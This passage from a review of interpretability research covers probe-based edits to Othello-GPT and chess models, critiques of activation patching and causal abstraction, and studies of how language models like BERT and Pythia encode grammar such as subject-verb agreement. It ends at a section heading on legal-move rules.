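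They also found a direction for "this disc was flipped by the latest move". Subtracting it for one of the flipped discs reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network's predictions also seem to depend on this information. This result is harder to interpret than the others because every disc that has just been flipped belongs to the player who made the move, so the "flipped" direction may overlap with the direction for the disc's owner.

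In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained a new copy of the network and found that adding a vector at one layer can be enough to change its predicted moves, if the vector has the right strength. One edit at layer 4 flipped two discs and gave nearly perfect predictions for the edited board. The strength of the edit may explain why this seems to conflict with what Li and colleagues found. A large added vector is harder for the next layer to reverse than a gradient edit that only just changes the probe's output.

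Baldwin also shows that an edit can change a square it wasn't meant to change. Flipping A1 from white to black should have made no difference to the legal moves in one position, but the network gave the legal move B4 a low probability. The probe's directions for A1 and B2 overlap, so the edit had turned B2 black as well, and the predictions were right for the board that the network now encoded. Either the network doesn't store the two squares separately, or the probe picked up a correlation between them. Such unintended changes can't be typical, since Lee and colleagues changed several squares at once with close to zero errors on average.

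A much cruder edit replaces the entire residual stream at the latest move. Baldwin inverted the probe's matrix, used it to turn a complete board from another game into a vector of 512 numbers, and overwrote the network's vector with it. This destroys anything the probe doesn't capture, yet the network still mostly separated legal from illegal moves on the new board. Over roughly 28,000 such edits, errors were lowest at layers 4 and 5, although the probe was most accurate at layer 6, so the layer where a probe reads the board best is not necessarily where the board has most influence. After earlier edits, the board mostly reverted to the real one, and later edits came after the network had already done some of the work of finding legal moves.

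Two other edits gave mixed results. When Baldwin changed whose turn it was in an early layer, the following layers recomputed the board with some squares wrong, and the network predicted mostly suitable moves. The other edit used a new network trained on games in which each player favoured one corner of the board. A probe identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy, but pushing the activations towards a different corner never fully reversed the preference, and it disturbed the encoded board. High probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether an edit will work. The same kind of probe reached 93% even on a network not trained on biased games, because discs pile up in the favoured corner.

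### Taking pieces off a chessboard

The Othello edits succeeded only on the network trained on random games. Karvonen reports that Nanda and colleagues had poor results when they tried the same methods on the network trained on human games. Karvonen's chess networks, which also learned from human games, were easier to edit.

In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece the network was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the direction for "my pawn is on c2" from the residual stream. The written game stayed the same. Karvonen then sampled five moves from the network and checked whether they were legal with the piece gone.

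| Network | Legal on the real board (%) | Legal with the piece removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8 | 90.4 |
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4 | 92.0 |

An edit that merely stopped the network from moving that one pawn would produce much of the rise from about 41% to over 90%. But in the 16-layer network, the edit did more than suppress the pawn's own moves. After the edit, 14.6% of moves were illegal on the real board, but only 8.0% were illegal with the pawn removed. At least 6.6% of moves were therefore legal only because the pawn was gone, for example because another piece moved onto its square. As a side effect, the probe detected the other pawns less distinctly after the edit.

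Karvonen also edited the network's estimate of the players' skill. One skill vector was the average of the network's activations over 2,000 games between strong players minus the average over 2,000 games between weak ones. Adding a skill vector raised the 16-layer network's win rate against the weakest setting of Stockfish from 69.6% to 72.3% in normal games, and from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. Karvonen suggests that random moves lower the network's estimate of the players' skill, and that it therefore predicts weak moves even though it can predict better ones.

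Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, repeated the removal of pieces on a much larger scale, with a 12-layer network and 498,058 edits. They measured how much of the network's total probability went to moves that were legal on the board with the piece removed. This share was about 41% without an edit and 88.8% after one.

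Adding random vectors of the same length left the network's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the probe's vectors. Length alone therefore does not explain why the probe's vectors changed the network's choice.

Two other kinds of edit failed. Davis and colleagues built some vectors from sparse autoencoders, but these left legal moves at about 41%, hardly better than no edit. They also tried adding the network's own activations from six tokens later in the same game. After this edit, only 62.0% of the probability fell on moves legal on the later board, and 55.0% on moves legal on the current one. They conclude that such a vector carries too much information. This is a harsh comparison, though, because they added the later vector to the current one instead of replacing the current one with it. The result mixes two boards, which also normally have different players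 to move, since six tokens are usually three single moves.

After an edit, the network can favor a move that is legal but unexpected for the edited board. In one example, the game began e2e4 d7d5, and the network gave 75.8% of its probability to capturing the pawn on d5. Davis and colleagues then edited the encoded board to place the black pawns as if Black had played e7e5 instead. This left White's e4 pawn with no legal move, and the network gave moving it almost no probability. The network put 76% on moving the d2 pawn, which is legal, but human players most often bring out a knight after e2e4 e7e5. This is only one example, but it suggests that the network did not treat the edited position quite like one reached by playing e7e5.

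Some evidence from chess goes against the idea that the encoded board affects which move the network predicts. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* found that the change in activations that alters the decoded board is almost at right angles to the change that alters the predicted move. When a network predicted an illegal move, the decoded board tended to match the real position rather than one where the move would be legal. The paper concludes that the board and the prediction are only weakly linked.

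This result suggests that a network can encode a correct board and still predict an illegal move. But the comparison used the activations from which the network directly predicts its next token. Earlier layers may have already used the board to find the legal moves, and if so, changing it at that stage would be too late to affect the prediction. Baldwin's whole-board edits in Othello fit this explanation, since they worked best in the middle layers.

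### One network, two sets of rules

The edits so far leave open whether a network's board code is tied to one particular game. Chawla and colleagues tested this by training networks on pairs of games:

| Game | Legal moves | What happens to outflanked discs |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | Ordinary Othello | All of them flip |
| NoMidFlip | As in Classic | Only the outermost two flip |
| DelFlank | Any empty square next to one of the player's own discs | They disappear |
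| Iago | As in Classic, but with the tokens for the squares scrambled | All of them flip |

DelFlank also starts with its discs spread out. Each mixed network was the same size as Othello-GPT and was trained on 20 million games of each kind, with no labels identifying which kind each game was. Every network's predictions were close to the best possible in both of its games.

Chawla and colleagues fitted linear probes for each game and then edited the board in one game with the probes from another. This worked nearly as well as using the game's own probes. For Classic and NoMidFlip, the probes' directions were nearly the same in the early and late layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means identical directions, and 0 means right angles). For Classic and DelFlank, the similarity was only about 0.67, but the Classic probes still worked on DelFlank boards. However, the edits were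 strong and applied at all eight layers, which Chawla and colleagues say may be more than necessary. A strong enough edit could succeed even if its direction were only partly right, so the games may share less than these results suggest.

Chawla and colleagues used Iago to test whether the board code depends on the tokens. The Classic and Iago directions initially had a similarity of only 0.03, but fitting a rotation of the 512-dimensional space to align them raised it to 0.98. A rotation in so many dimensions can produce a lot of alignment by chance, but shuffled probes reached only 0.68.

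They then ran a stricter test, using a single rotation for the whole network. They fitted it to the activations from matching Classic and Iago games, gave the network new Classic games, and rotated the residual stream at one layer. Rotating at any of the first seven layers made the network predict the matching Iago moves almost perfectly. If the network had learned separate rules about each game's tokens, we would have little reason to expect one rotation to convert between them at so many layers. Rules about the contents of squares could still produce this result. At layer 8, the rotation worked well only at the start of a game, since no layers remained to process the rotated board.

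### How the network selects a set of rules

Many openings are legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. The best prediction is then an average over the two games, weighted by how likely each one is, so the network needs both boards and an estimate of which game is being played. Its directions for a square differed between the games mainly where the square's contents were likely to differ. At layer 8, the probability of different contents explained 95% of the variation in how much the directions differed.

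To find where the network works out the game, Chawla and colleagues trained a probe to estimate the probability of each game and then switched off one component at a time. Three components stood out:

- The layer-4 MLP strengthens a weak early signal about fivefold. It writes mainly to squares whose contents differ between the two games.
- Head 5 in the attention part of layer 5 passes the signal on. Switching it off lowered the probe's margin for the right game by 1.77, compared with 0.17 for the next most important head in that layer.
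- The layer-5 MLP processes the signal further.

They then steered this circuit in openings that fitted both games, and measured how the model split its probability between moves legal only in Classic and moves legal only in NoMidFlip. The Classic moves got 48% without steering, 1% with steering towards NoMidFlip, and only 68% with steering towards Classic. Steering the second most important head instead had no effect, so it's unlikely that just any push in layer 5 would have produced these shifts. It's unclear why steering towards NoMidFlip worked so much better than steering towards Classic.

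An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this circuit, because switching it off reduced the probability on legal moves only slightly, from 99.9% to 96.4%. But the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose roughly a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%.

The network handles Classic and DelFlank differently because their games diverge quickly. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19,500 would still be legal in Classic at move 5, and about 19 at move 10. If a longer list of moves fits both games, it almost certainly comes from Classic. For such lists, the Classic probes at layer 5 were about 99% accurate and the DelFlank probes only about 67%, so the network had largely stopped encoding the DelFlank board.

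Steering at layers 2 and 3 could change the game, but steering at layer 5 no longer could. After an edit at layer 2, the accuracy of the DelFlank probe at layer 5 rose from 67% to 77%. So the network represents only one game from early on if the other is very unlikely, and represents both boards if both games remain plausible. Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once, on equal numbers of games from each pair, so it is unclear how far this pattern holds for other mixtures.

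### Edits that open a new path

An edit can produce the expected output for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many editing methods push activations outside their range in normal runs. This can be harmless, but it can also mislead researchers if the network responds to the unusual activations in a way it otherwise never would. Othello edits clearly carry this risk, especially when the target board cannot occur in any game.

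Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a simple example of how an edit can mislead. A network takes a number x and computes three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x). Its output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

Only h₃ carries the number to the output. The first value, h₁, varies with the input but has no effect, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero. Now take the activations for x = 1 and replace their component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the one from x = 5:

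- before the edit: h = (1, 0, 1), so y = 1
- after the edit: h = (3, 2, 1), so y = 2·2 + 1 = 5

The output is the same as if the edit had changed the stored number, but h₃ is still 1. The edit used the variation in h₁ to switch on h₂, which normally does nothing.

Makelov and colleagues then found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives milk to somebody, so the next word should be "Mary". The researchers copied in activations from a version that began with "John and Mary", to make the model respond as if the names were in the other order. The table shows how much this reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the preference was reversed on average.

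| What they copied | Preference lost (%) | Predictions changed to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A whole MLP layer | −8 | 0.0 |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same direction, minus its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same direction, minus its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Copying one direction within the MLP layer had a large effect, even though copying the whole layer had almost none. Most of that effect disappeared once Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the layer's output. The direction in the residual stream did not have this problem, and they argue that edits there are less prone to it.

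Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They see such effects as ordinary facts about how activations vary, and show that the test can also reject a correct explanation. In the small network, h₃ carries the number, but after removing the disconnected part of its direction, the same edit gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also think changing 4.2% of predictions counts as a failure to find anything, since their own work has achieved about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters, because several components often contribute to one prediction.

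Wu and colleagues are right that removing the disconnected part is not a reliable test by itself. But their point doesn't explain why one direction had a much larger effect than the layer that contains it. Comparing the direction with the whole layer is still a useful check.

The Othello and chess edits are less likely than the MLP edit to work through a normally inactive path, because they act on the residual stream. Such a path would also have to produce the right legal moves for thousands of different altered boards, including impossible ones. It would therefore have to contain many of the rules of Othello, and it's hard to see how training would have produced a path like that if the network never used it.

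How researchers choose the direction also matters. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that probes trained without regularisation (a constraint on their weights) tend to find directions that don't behave as expected in interventions. One of its tests copies the value along a direction from one person's name to another's and checks whether a language model's estimate of the birth year changes accordingly. This keeps the size of the edit natural, but it doesn't rule out the problem that Makelov and colleagues describe, because their edits copy values in the same way.

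### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more general objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. It concerns causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Researchers train a reversible map φ that turns the activations into a new set of variables, some of which should match the algorithm's variables. They run the network on two inputs, copy one variable from the second run into the first, and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. If the output changes as the algorithm's would, the algorithm passes the test.

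Sutter and colleagues prove that, if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task passes this test on every network, provided that:

- the possible inputs can be listed (there may be infinitely many);
- every layer keeps different inputs distinct;
- every output is reachable from some activations at every layer;
- the order of the algorithm's steps can be matched to the network's layers;
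- the network solves the task.

Roughly, if activations identify the input, a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's output and then produce activations that lead the network to give that output. The map is then performing the computation, so the test shows nothing about how the network solves the task.

In practice, such maps could be trained even for networks that could not solve the task. On the "Mary and John" problem, nonlinear maps scored 100% with language models that had random weights. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a large nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's real performance much more closely.

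The nonlinear maps also failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore think generalisation should be central to such tests. They find the results for linear maps intuitively encouraging but say they can't justify that intuition formally. Some linear maps also scored higher on the task than the network itself did.

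The objection is weaker against the Othello experiments because researchers trained the probes differently. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make the edited network give the desired output. A board probe is trained only to match activations with boards, without using the moves that the network predicts after an edit. Checking whether an edit changes those moves as expected is therefore a real test, although researchers tune the strength of the edits and choose which layers to edit. The linear edits are the most convincing, since a fixed vector for each square and label leaves little room for the probe to compute the legal moves itself.

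## Changing grammatical information in language models

Probes can read a good deal of grammar from language models, but most studies of syntax don't change that information to test whether the network uses it. The Othello experiments replaced one board position with another inside the network. Researchers first used a cruder method on language models, erasing a grammatical property and measuring how much worse the network became at predicting words.

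### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed this test for BERT. Suppose a linear probe detects nouns with the weighted sum θ·h, where h is a word's vector and θ holds the probe's weights. To erase what the probe reads, they replace h with

h′ = h − (θ·h / θ·θ) θ

This projection removes the part of h that lies along θ and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, with θ = (1, 1) and h = (2, 1), θ·h is 3 and θ·θ is 2, so h′ = (2, 1) − 1.5 × (1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5). The probe's sum is now 0 for every word, so it no longer separates nouns from other words. A new probe might still identify nouns using a different direction, so Elazar and colleagues train another probe on the changed vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat until a linear probe does no better than guessing the most common label.

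Any large change to the vectors could harm the predictions, so as a control they also remove the same number of random directions. The table shows the results for the vectors after BERT's last layer, which have 768 numbers each. In these runs, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and BERT got 94% right before any removal.

| Property | Most common label (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words correct after removal (%) | Words correct after random removal (%) |
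|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

How easily a probe detects a property is a poor guide to how much the network uses it. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage done by erasing the property. A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet erasing that information did no harm. Erasing link types caused the largest loss, although their probe accuracy was the lowest.

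I put more weight on the phrase-boundary result than on the correlation, because the correlation rests on six properties and compares removing 22 directions with removing 738. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance. The phrase-boundary result applies only to the last layer, though. Erasing phrase boundaries in the middle layers did reduce accuracy somewhat when the word was hidden, as it is in BERT's training.

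As one would expect, erasing part-of-speech information led BERT to put nouns and verbs where function words belonged, for example "rotate" instead of "and". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number of such replacements rose from 200 to 3,982. BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns.

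The measured size of the damage is less reliable. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average vector for that label and the average for all the others. LEACE also removes few directions, and provably removes all the linear information about a property. The table gives the percentage of words that BERT still got right, with the result for random directions in brackets.

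| Property | Repeated probes | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

In this repetition, the original method did less damage than random removal for two of the three properties, so it provides no evidence that BERT uses them. The newer methods do provide evidence, but the loss for link types shrinks from about 85 percentage points to between 7 and 15, which means most of the original loss came from damage to other information. Even the newer comparison may somewhat overstate the evidence, because 45 random directions out of 768 account for only about 6% of the variation in the vectors on average, and the directions that separate parts of speech probably account for more.

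### Agreement between subject and verb

Subject-verb agreement is a narrower test than part of speech, which matters for nearly every word. The correct verb form depends on one feature of one word, whether the subject is singular or plural. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, give the example "The key to the cabinets is next to the coins". The verb has to agree with "key", although "cabinets" is nearer and plural. A network that matched the verb to the most recent noun would prefer "are".

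Finlayson and colleagues set single neurons to the values they would have had if the subject's grammatical number were different. In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, which both predict the next token, they found two mechanisms for agreement, one of which was active only when the subject and verb were adjacent. That looks more like a set of rules than one general procedure, although a third network, XLNet, used the same mechanism throughout. GPT-2 preferred the correct verb more strongly when adverbs separated it from the subject. In other networks, such adverbs made structural probes much less accurate, which is another reason not to assume that a probe's errors are also the network's.

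Other early studies edited directions instead of neurons. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) altered how BERT encodes relative clauses, instead of erasing the information, and measured the effect on agreement. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) erased singular and plural from BERT's vectors, which made agreement worse. The study found that BERT encodes number along different directions for nouns and for verbs. Number information passes from subject to verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other words.

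Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, assembled 29 tests of this kind for Pythia, a family of next-token predictors with saved copies from throughout training. Their edits change a vector h along a single direction a of length 1:

h ← h + (a·s − a·h) a

Here s is the vector at the same place in a matching sentence, such as one with a plural subject. When a was a direction found by a linear probe, the edit shifted the odds between the two possible continuations by a factor of about 30 in the largest model, while a random direction had almost no effect. So at least some directions that probes find affect predictions. Directions trained specifically to change the output had a much larger effect, but that training can also make a network produce arbitrary outputs. After Arora and colleagues adjusted for this, the probe directions did better than the trained ones in every model with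 at least 160 million parameters.

### Patching one pair of sentences

Activation patching needs no probe, only two sentences that differ in the feature of interest:

- The key to the cabinet → is
- The keys to the cabinet → are

The researcher copies the activations of certain components from a run on the second sentence into a run on the first. If those components encode whether the subject is singular or plural, the network should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is", even though its input still contains "key".

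In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) did this with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, copying only 18 MLP neurons and one attention head. Their score is log(p(is) / p(are)), or the equivalent for other verbs. The table gives averages over 192 pairs, described in terms of the example.

| Run | Score | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| "The key to the cabinet" | +3.48 | 32 to 1 for "is" |
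| "The keys to the cabinet" | −3.48 | 32 to 1 for "are" |
| "The key…", with the 19 components copied from "The keys…" | −2.29 | 10 to 1 for "are" |
| "The key…", with the 19 components set to their average values | +0.76 | 2 to 1 for "is" |

The patch moves the score by 5.77 out of a possible 6.96, or 83%. Patching that head together with all the neurons in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons, raises this to 88%.

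In this circuit, ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns, but about equally weakly to singular nouns and words that aren't nouns. The head carries this signal to the end of the prompt, where eight more neurons shift the preference between the two verb forms, some of them towards the wrong one. One of the head's 256 directions has about the same effect as the whole head.

Yao and colleagues found the circuit using sentences with a prepositional phrase, but it also works in sentences with relative clauses, sentences with no distracting words, and 80 sentences from Wikipedia. Patching achieved between 78% and 89% of the full shift in these tests. Patching failed when they added an adverb to the end of the prompt. They chose and pruned the neurons partly by hand, and don't regard the circuit as the network's complete mechanism for agreement.

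The circuit contains neurons that detect plurals and a head that carries their signal, but it doesn't show how the head picks out "key" instead of "cabinet", which is the most interesting step for the dispute about rules and trees. The head might follow something like a parse, or a rule of thumb such as "ignore a noun that follows a preposition". The errors that remain at the end of training occur when the distracting noun differs in number from the subject, so the selection is imperfect.

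### A circuit that shrinks

Yao and colleagues also tracked agreement through training, in this network and in ten training runs of a 410-million-parameter version. They counted an answer as correct only if the network chose the right verb for both sentences of a pair. No network had reached 2% accuracy by step 512 of 143,000. By step 2,000, the smaller networks had a median accuracy of 96.9%, which later fell to 91.7%.

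The components kept changing long after the behaviour had settled. In the larger network, two heads in layer 15 carried most of the signal at first, but by step 18,000 the head in layer 13 had become the most important. Many of the same neurons stayed involved and began to feed into the new head. No network had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

The circuit also tended to shrink over the first half of training, though not smoothly. To measure its size, Yao and colleagues counted how many neurons at the subject were needed to account for half of the effect. In the larger network, the count was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. In two of the smaller networks, the count jumped after sudden setbacks in training. Yao and colleagues suggest that a loose collection of useful features comes first and helps a more specialised circuit form,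 but they haven't tested this. If they are right, the same network could rely on something close to many local rules early on and on a more general mechanism later, with little change in its accuracy.

### Do different constructions share components?

If a network represents agreement in a general way, the same components should handle "the keys are", "these keys" and "the girls hurt themselves". Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested this in seven language models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of the 67 kinds of sentence pair in BLiMP, they selected the 1% of units (single numbers in the residual stream) whose size differed most reliably between correct and incorrect sentences.

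The sets of units found using two halves of the data for the same grammatical phenomenon overlapped by 63% to 95%. Switching off a phenomenon's units lowered accuracy on new pairs by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek to 20.9 in Gemma.

The three kinds of agreement shared about 15% to 23% of their units with one another but only 6% to 8% with phenomena that don't involve agreement. Russian and Chinese showed broadly similar patterns in Gemma. Across 57 languages, pairs of languages with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement.

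This is suggestive, but the ablations tested each phenomenon's units only on that phenomenon. They didn't test whether switching off the units for "these keys" would also impair agreement in "the keys are". The units for agreement also overlapped by 13% with those that responded when a noun or verb was swapped for an unsuitable one, which isn't far below the overlap between kinds of agreement. And because the method compares whole sentences with and without an error, some of these units may react to a mismatch after it occurs and play no part in choosing the verb.

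In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) used activation patching to look for shared syntactic mechanisms in five Pythia and Gemma 3 models. They studied filler-gap dependencies, where a word such as "who" stands in for something missing later in the sentence. "The man knows who the teacher liked" is complete, but "The man knows that the teacher liked" still needs an object, such as "her".

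In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the same three attention heads stood out in all seven filler-gap constructions, which included questions, relative clauses and sentences like "It was the man that the boss scared". They did not show the same pattern in a control task about capital cities. For words like "any", which need a context such as "No student…", the components that mattered varied between the eight constructions, perhaps because whether "any" is allowed depends on meaning as well as structure.

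The patching results stayed much the same on sentences with new vocabulary and new templates. Directions trained to change the output did not work on those sentences, which suggests that they were fitted to the wording of the training examples. Earlier work that relied on trained directions may have the same problem. The patching results also give some support to the explanation based on heads.

Kumon and Yanaka also multiplied the output of the three heads by up to 1.5. Accuracy on BLiMP's filler-gap sentences generally rose, except where it was already near the maximum. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement improved only where a phrase or clause separated the subject from the verb. The heads may therefore help with structural links across intervening words in general. But the mechanism didn't develop at the same speed for all constructions. Embedded questions like the one above are about 15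 times as common as sentences of the type "Who the dancer is listening to is…". Patching effects for the common type neared their final strength by step 4,000, while those for the rare type still hadn't by step 10,000. A network that had learned one abstract rule would presumably apply it to both types at once, so it seems more likely that the mechanisms for each construction started out separate and later converged.

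### Swapping one parse for another

Most edits to language models change one feature at a time, while an edit to an Othello model can replace the entire board position it represents. Two studies have come closer to this kind of edit by changing a language model's parse of a sentence.

In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) used sentences with two valid trees, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word is "were" if she saw both the boy and the dog, or "was" if "the dog" starts a new clause. They adjusted BERT's vectors in small steps until a distance probe gave the tree they wanted, much as Li and colleagues later did with boards. Edits towards the "were" tree made plural verbs more likely, with significant effects at layers 6 to 14, among others. Edits in a second kind of ambiguous sentence worked similarly.

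Changes made with nonlinear distance probes worked better than those made with linear ones, and changes made with depth probes had no consistent effect. In a version of BERT retrained to answer questions, the probes recovered syntax trees well, but changing the trees had no consistent effect on the answers, so that network may encode syntax it no longer uses.

In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (2022), Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues also edited grammatical information, in their case inside GPT-2, which predicts each word using only the words before it. In "Even though the band left the party", the party may be what the band left, or the subject of a new clause ("went on"). They edited GPT-2's representation of the unfinished parse to favour one reading or the other. With one of their three probe designs, the predictions shifted as expected, and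 in the best case the matching continuation became about eight times as likely. But the probabilities of continuations that fitted both readings, or neither, didn't change as expected, and Eisape and colleagues describe the effects as small in absolute terms.

Researchers have swapped whole parses in language models, but the evidence is much weaker than for Othello. Othello's rules determine the correct board and every legal move on it, and edited networks predict nearly all of those moves correctly. Linguists don't all accept the same tree for a sentence, so an edit may fail only because the researchers chose the wrong scheme. A successful edit shifts probability between a few words or continuations, in sentences built from a handful of templates.

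The parse edits also included no test like the Othello boards that no legal game can reach, which were the best evidence that the network wasn't using rules about particular sequences of moves. Both studies switched the network from one reading to another that the words already allowed. A network could pass that test without representing a tree if it had one local rule for "the boy and the dog were" and another for "the dog was". Editing the network to represent a tree that the words rule out would be a harder test, but it's not obvious what the correct next word would be.

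## How game-playing networks compute the board and choose moves

The board edits show that Othello-GPT's later layers use the encoded board, but they don't show how the earlier layers compute it from a list of moves or how the later layers use it to compute the legal moves. Linear probes make both steps easier to trace. Because the residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, researchers can calculate how much each attention head or MLP neuron contributed to its value along the direction that a linear probe finds for "D5 is mine".

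This literature counts from zero. Othello-GPT's eight layers are therefore layers 0 to 7, and L1N421 is neuron 421 in layer 1.

### Which squares are occupied

A square stays occupied once a player moves there, so the network can compute which squares are empty without working out any flips. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer do most of this computation by broadcasting each move to all later positions in the move sequence. They calculated a head's output when attending to a move such as A4, and compared it with the probe's direction for "A4 is empty". The cosine similarity averaged −0.862 over the 60 squares, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. A probe that only distinguished empty from occupied squares was 76.8% accurate before the first attention step and 98.9% accurate immediately after it.

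The working notes *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* report that the latest move is already present in the vector for its own token, and that heads in layer 0 supply the older ones. Head 2 passes on the previous move and head 3 the one before that. This agrees with another finding by Nanda and colleagues, that heads 3 and 6 (numbered from zero) attend only to one player's moves and heads 0, 2 and 7 only to the other's.

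### Why the network can't replay the game

Working out who owns each disc is harder. A transformer with eight layers can't replay a whole game from the opening board, updating it after every move, because each layer can use results from earlier moves only if lower layers computed them. If the board after move 20 is ready at layer 3, the board after move 21 can't be built from it before layer 4. A full replay would need about one layer per move, and a game can have 60 moves.

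If any two neighbouring updates in a chain can be merged into one, a chain of 60 takes only six rounds of merging. This shortcut doesn't help much in Othello, because which discs a move flips depends on the board before it, so two moves together have no simple combined effect.

The network's representation of which discs were just flipped could help it work out who owns each disc. The linear probe for these flips reached an F1 score of 0.75 at the earliest point that Nanda and colleagues measured and 0.97 in the later layers. A disc belongs to whoever last placed or flipped it, so its owner would be easy to find if every earlier position held a correct list of flips. But the flips at an earlier move depend on the board at that time, which the network is still working out in the same layers, so each layer can use only a rough version of the earlier boards. The network could use a rough board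 to estimate the flips, then use those flips to improve the board. Nobody has shown that it does this, though it would fit the way the probes' accuracy rises from layer to layer.

### One neuron's rule

In 2024, researchers trying to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT suggested that it computes the board with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board and are often but not always right. They could not rule out that the network also has a more general algorithm.

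Their best-documented example comes from another set of working notes, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*. It concerns the neuron L1N421, which carries out this rule:

If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

"Yours" is the right label for discs that A4 flips, because the player who has just moved is the opponent of the player to move. But a disc on A4 can also capture along the edge or a diagonal and leave B4 and C4 alone, so the rule is a guess. It works as follows:

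1. L0N260 fires when A4 is the latest move, and this pushes L1N421 to fire.
2. Heads 1, 4 and 5 in layer 0 carry information about whether B4 was played earlier. If it was, they keep another neuron, L0N377, switched off.
3. If B4 is still empty, L0N377 fires and cancels the push, so L1N421 stays off.
4. If L1N421 does fire, it writes "yours" for B4, C4 and D4 into the residual stream.

The notes don't trace how the network checks C4. Heads 1, 4 and 5 are the three heads that Nanda and colleagues did not list as following only one player. That makes sense because it doesn't matter here who played on B4.

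The notes follow the neuron through 50 games:

| Position after A4 is played | Games | L1N421 | Its effect on B4 and C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B4 and C4 both belong to the player who played A4 | 37 | fires | right |
| B4 or C4 is empty | 6 | stays off | none |
| B4 or C4 belongs to the other player | 7 | fires | wrong for at least one square |

In the seven games where the neuron was wrong, the network had computed the right owner by layer 4, so other components must have outweighed the neuron.

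Other neurons contribute even when this neuron is right. In the first game studied, it supplied about 37% of the change that settled C4 as "yours". About 60% of its activation came from A4 having just been played, so the rule accounts for roughly 22% of the change. Two other neurons with similar effects on the same line of squares supplied much of the rest.

This is one well-understood neuron, and the evidence that the network uses many such rules is partly indirect. The group found that the probe's classification of a square often changes back and forth between layers 0 and 4, as one would expect if the network combined many fallible rules. However, they used a single probe trained on layer 6 for all the layers, which may exaggerate the changes.

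### Rules for legal moves

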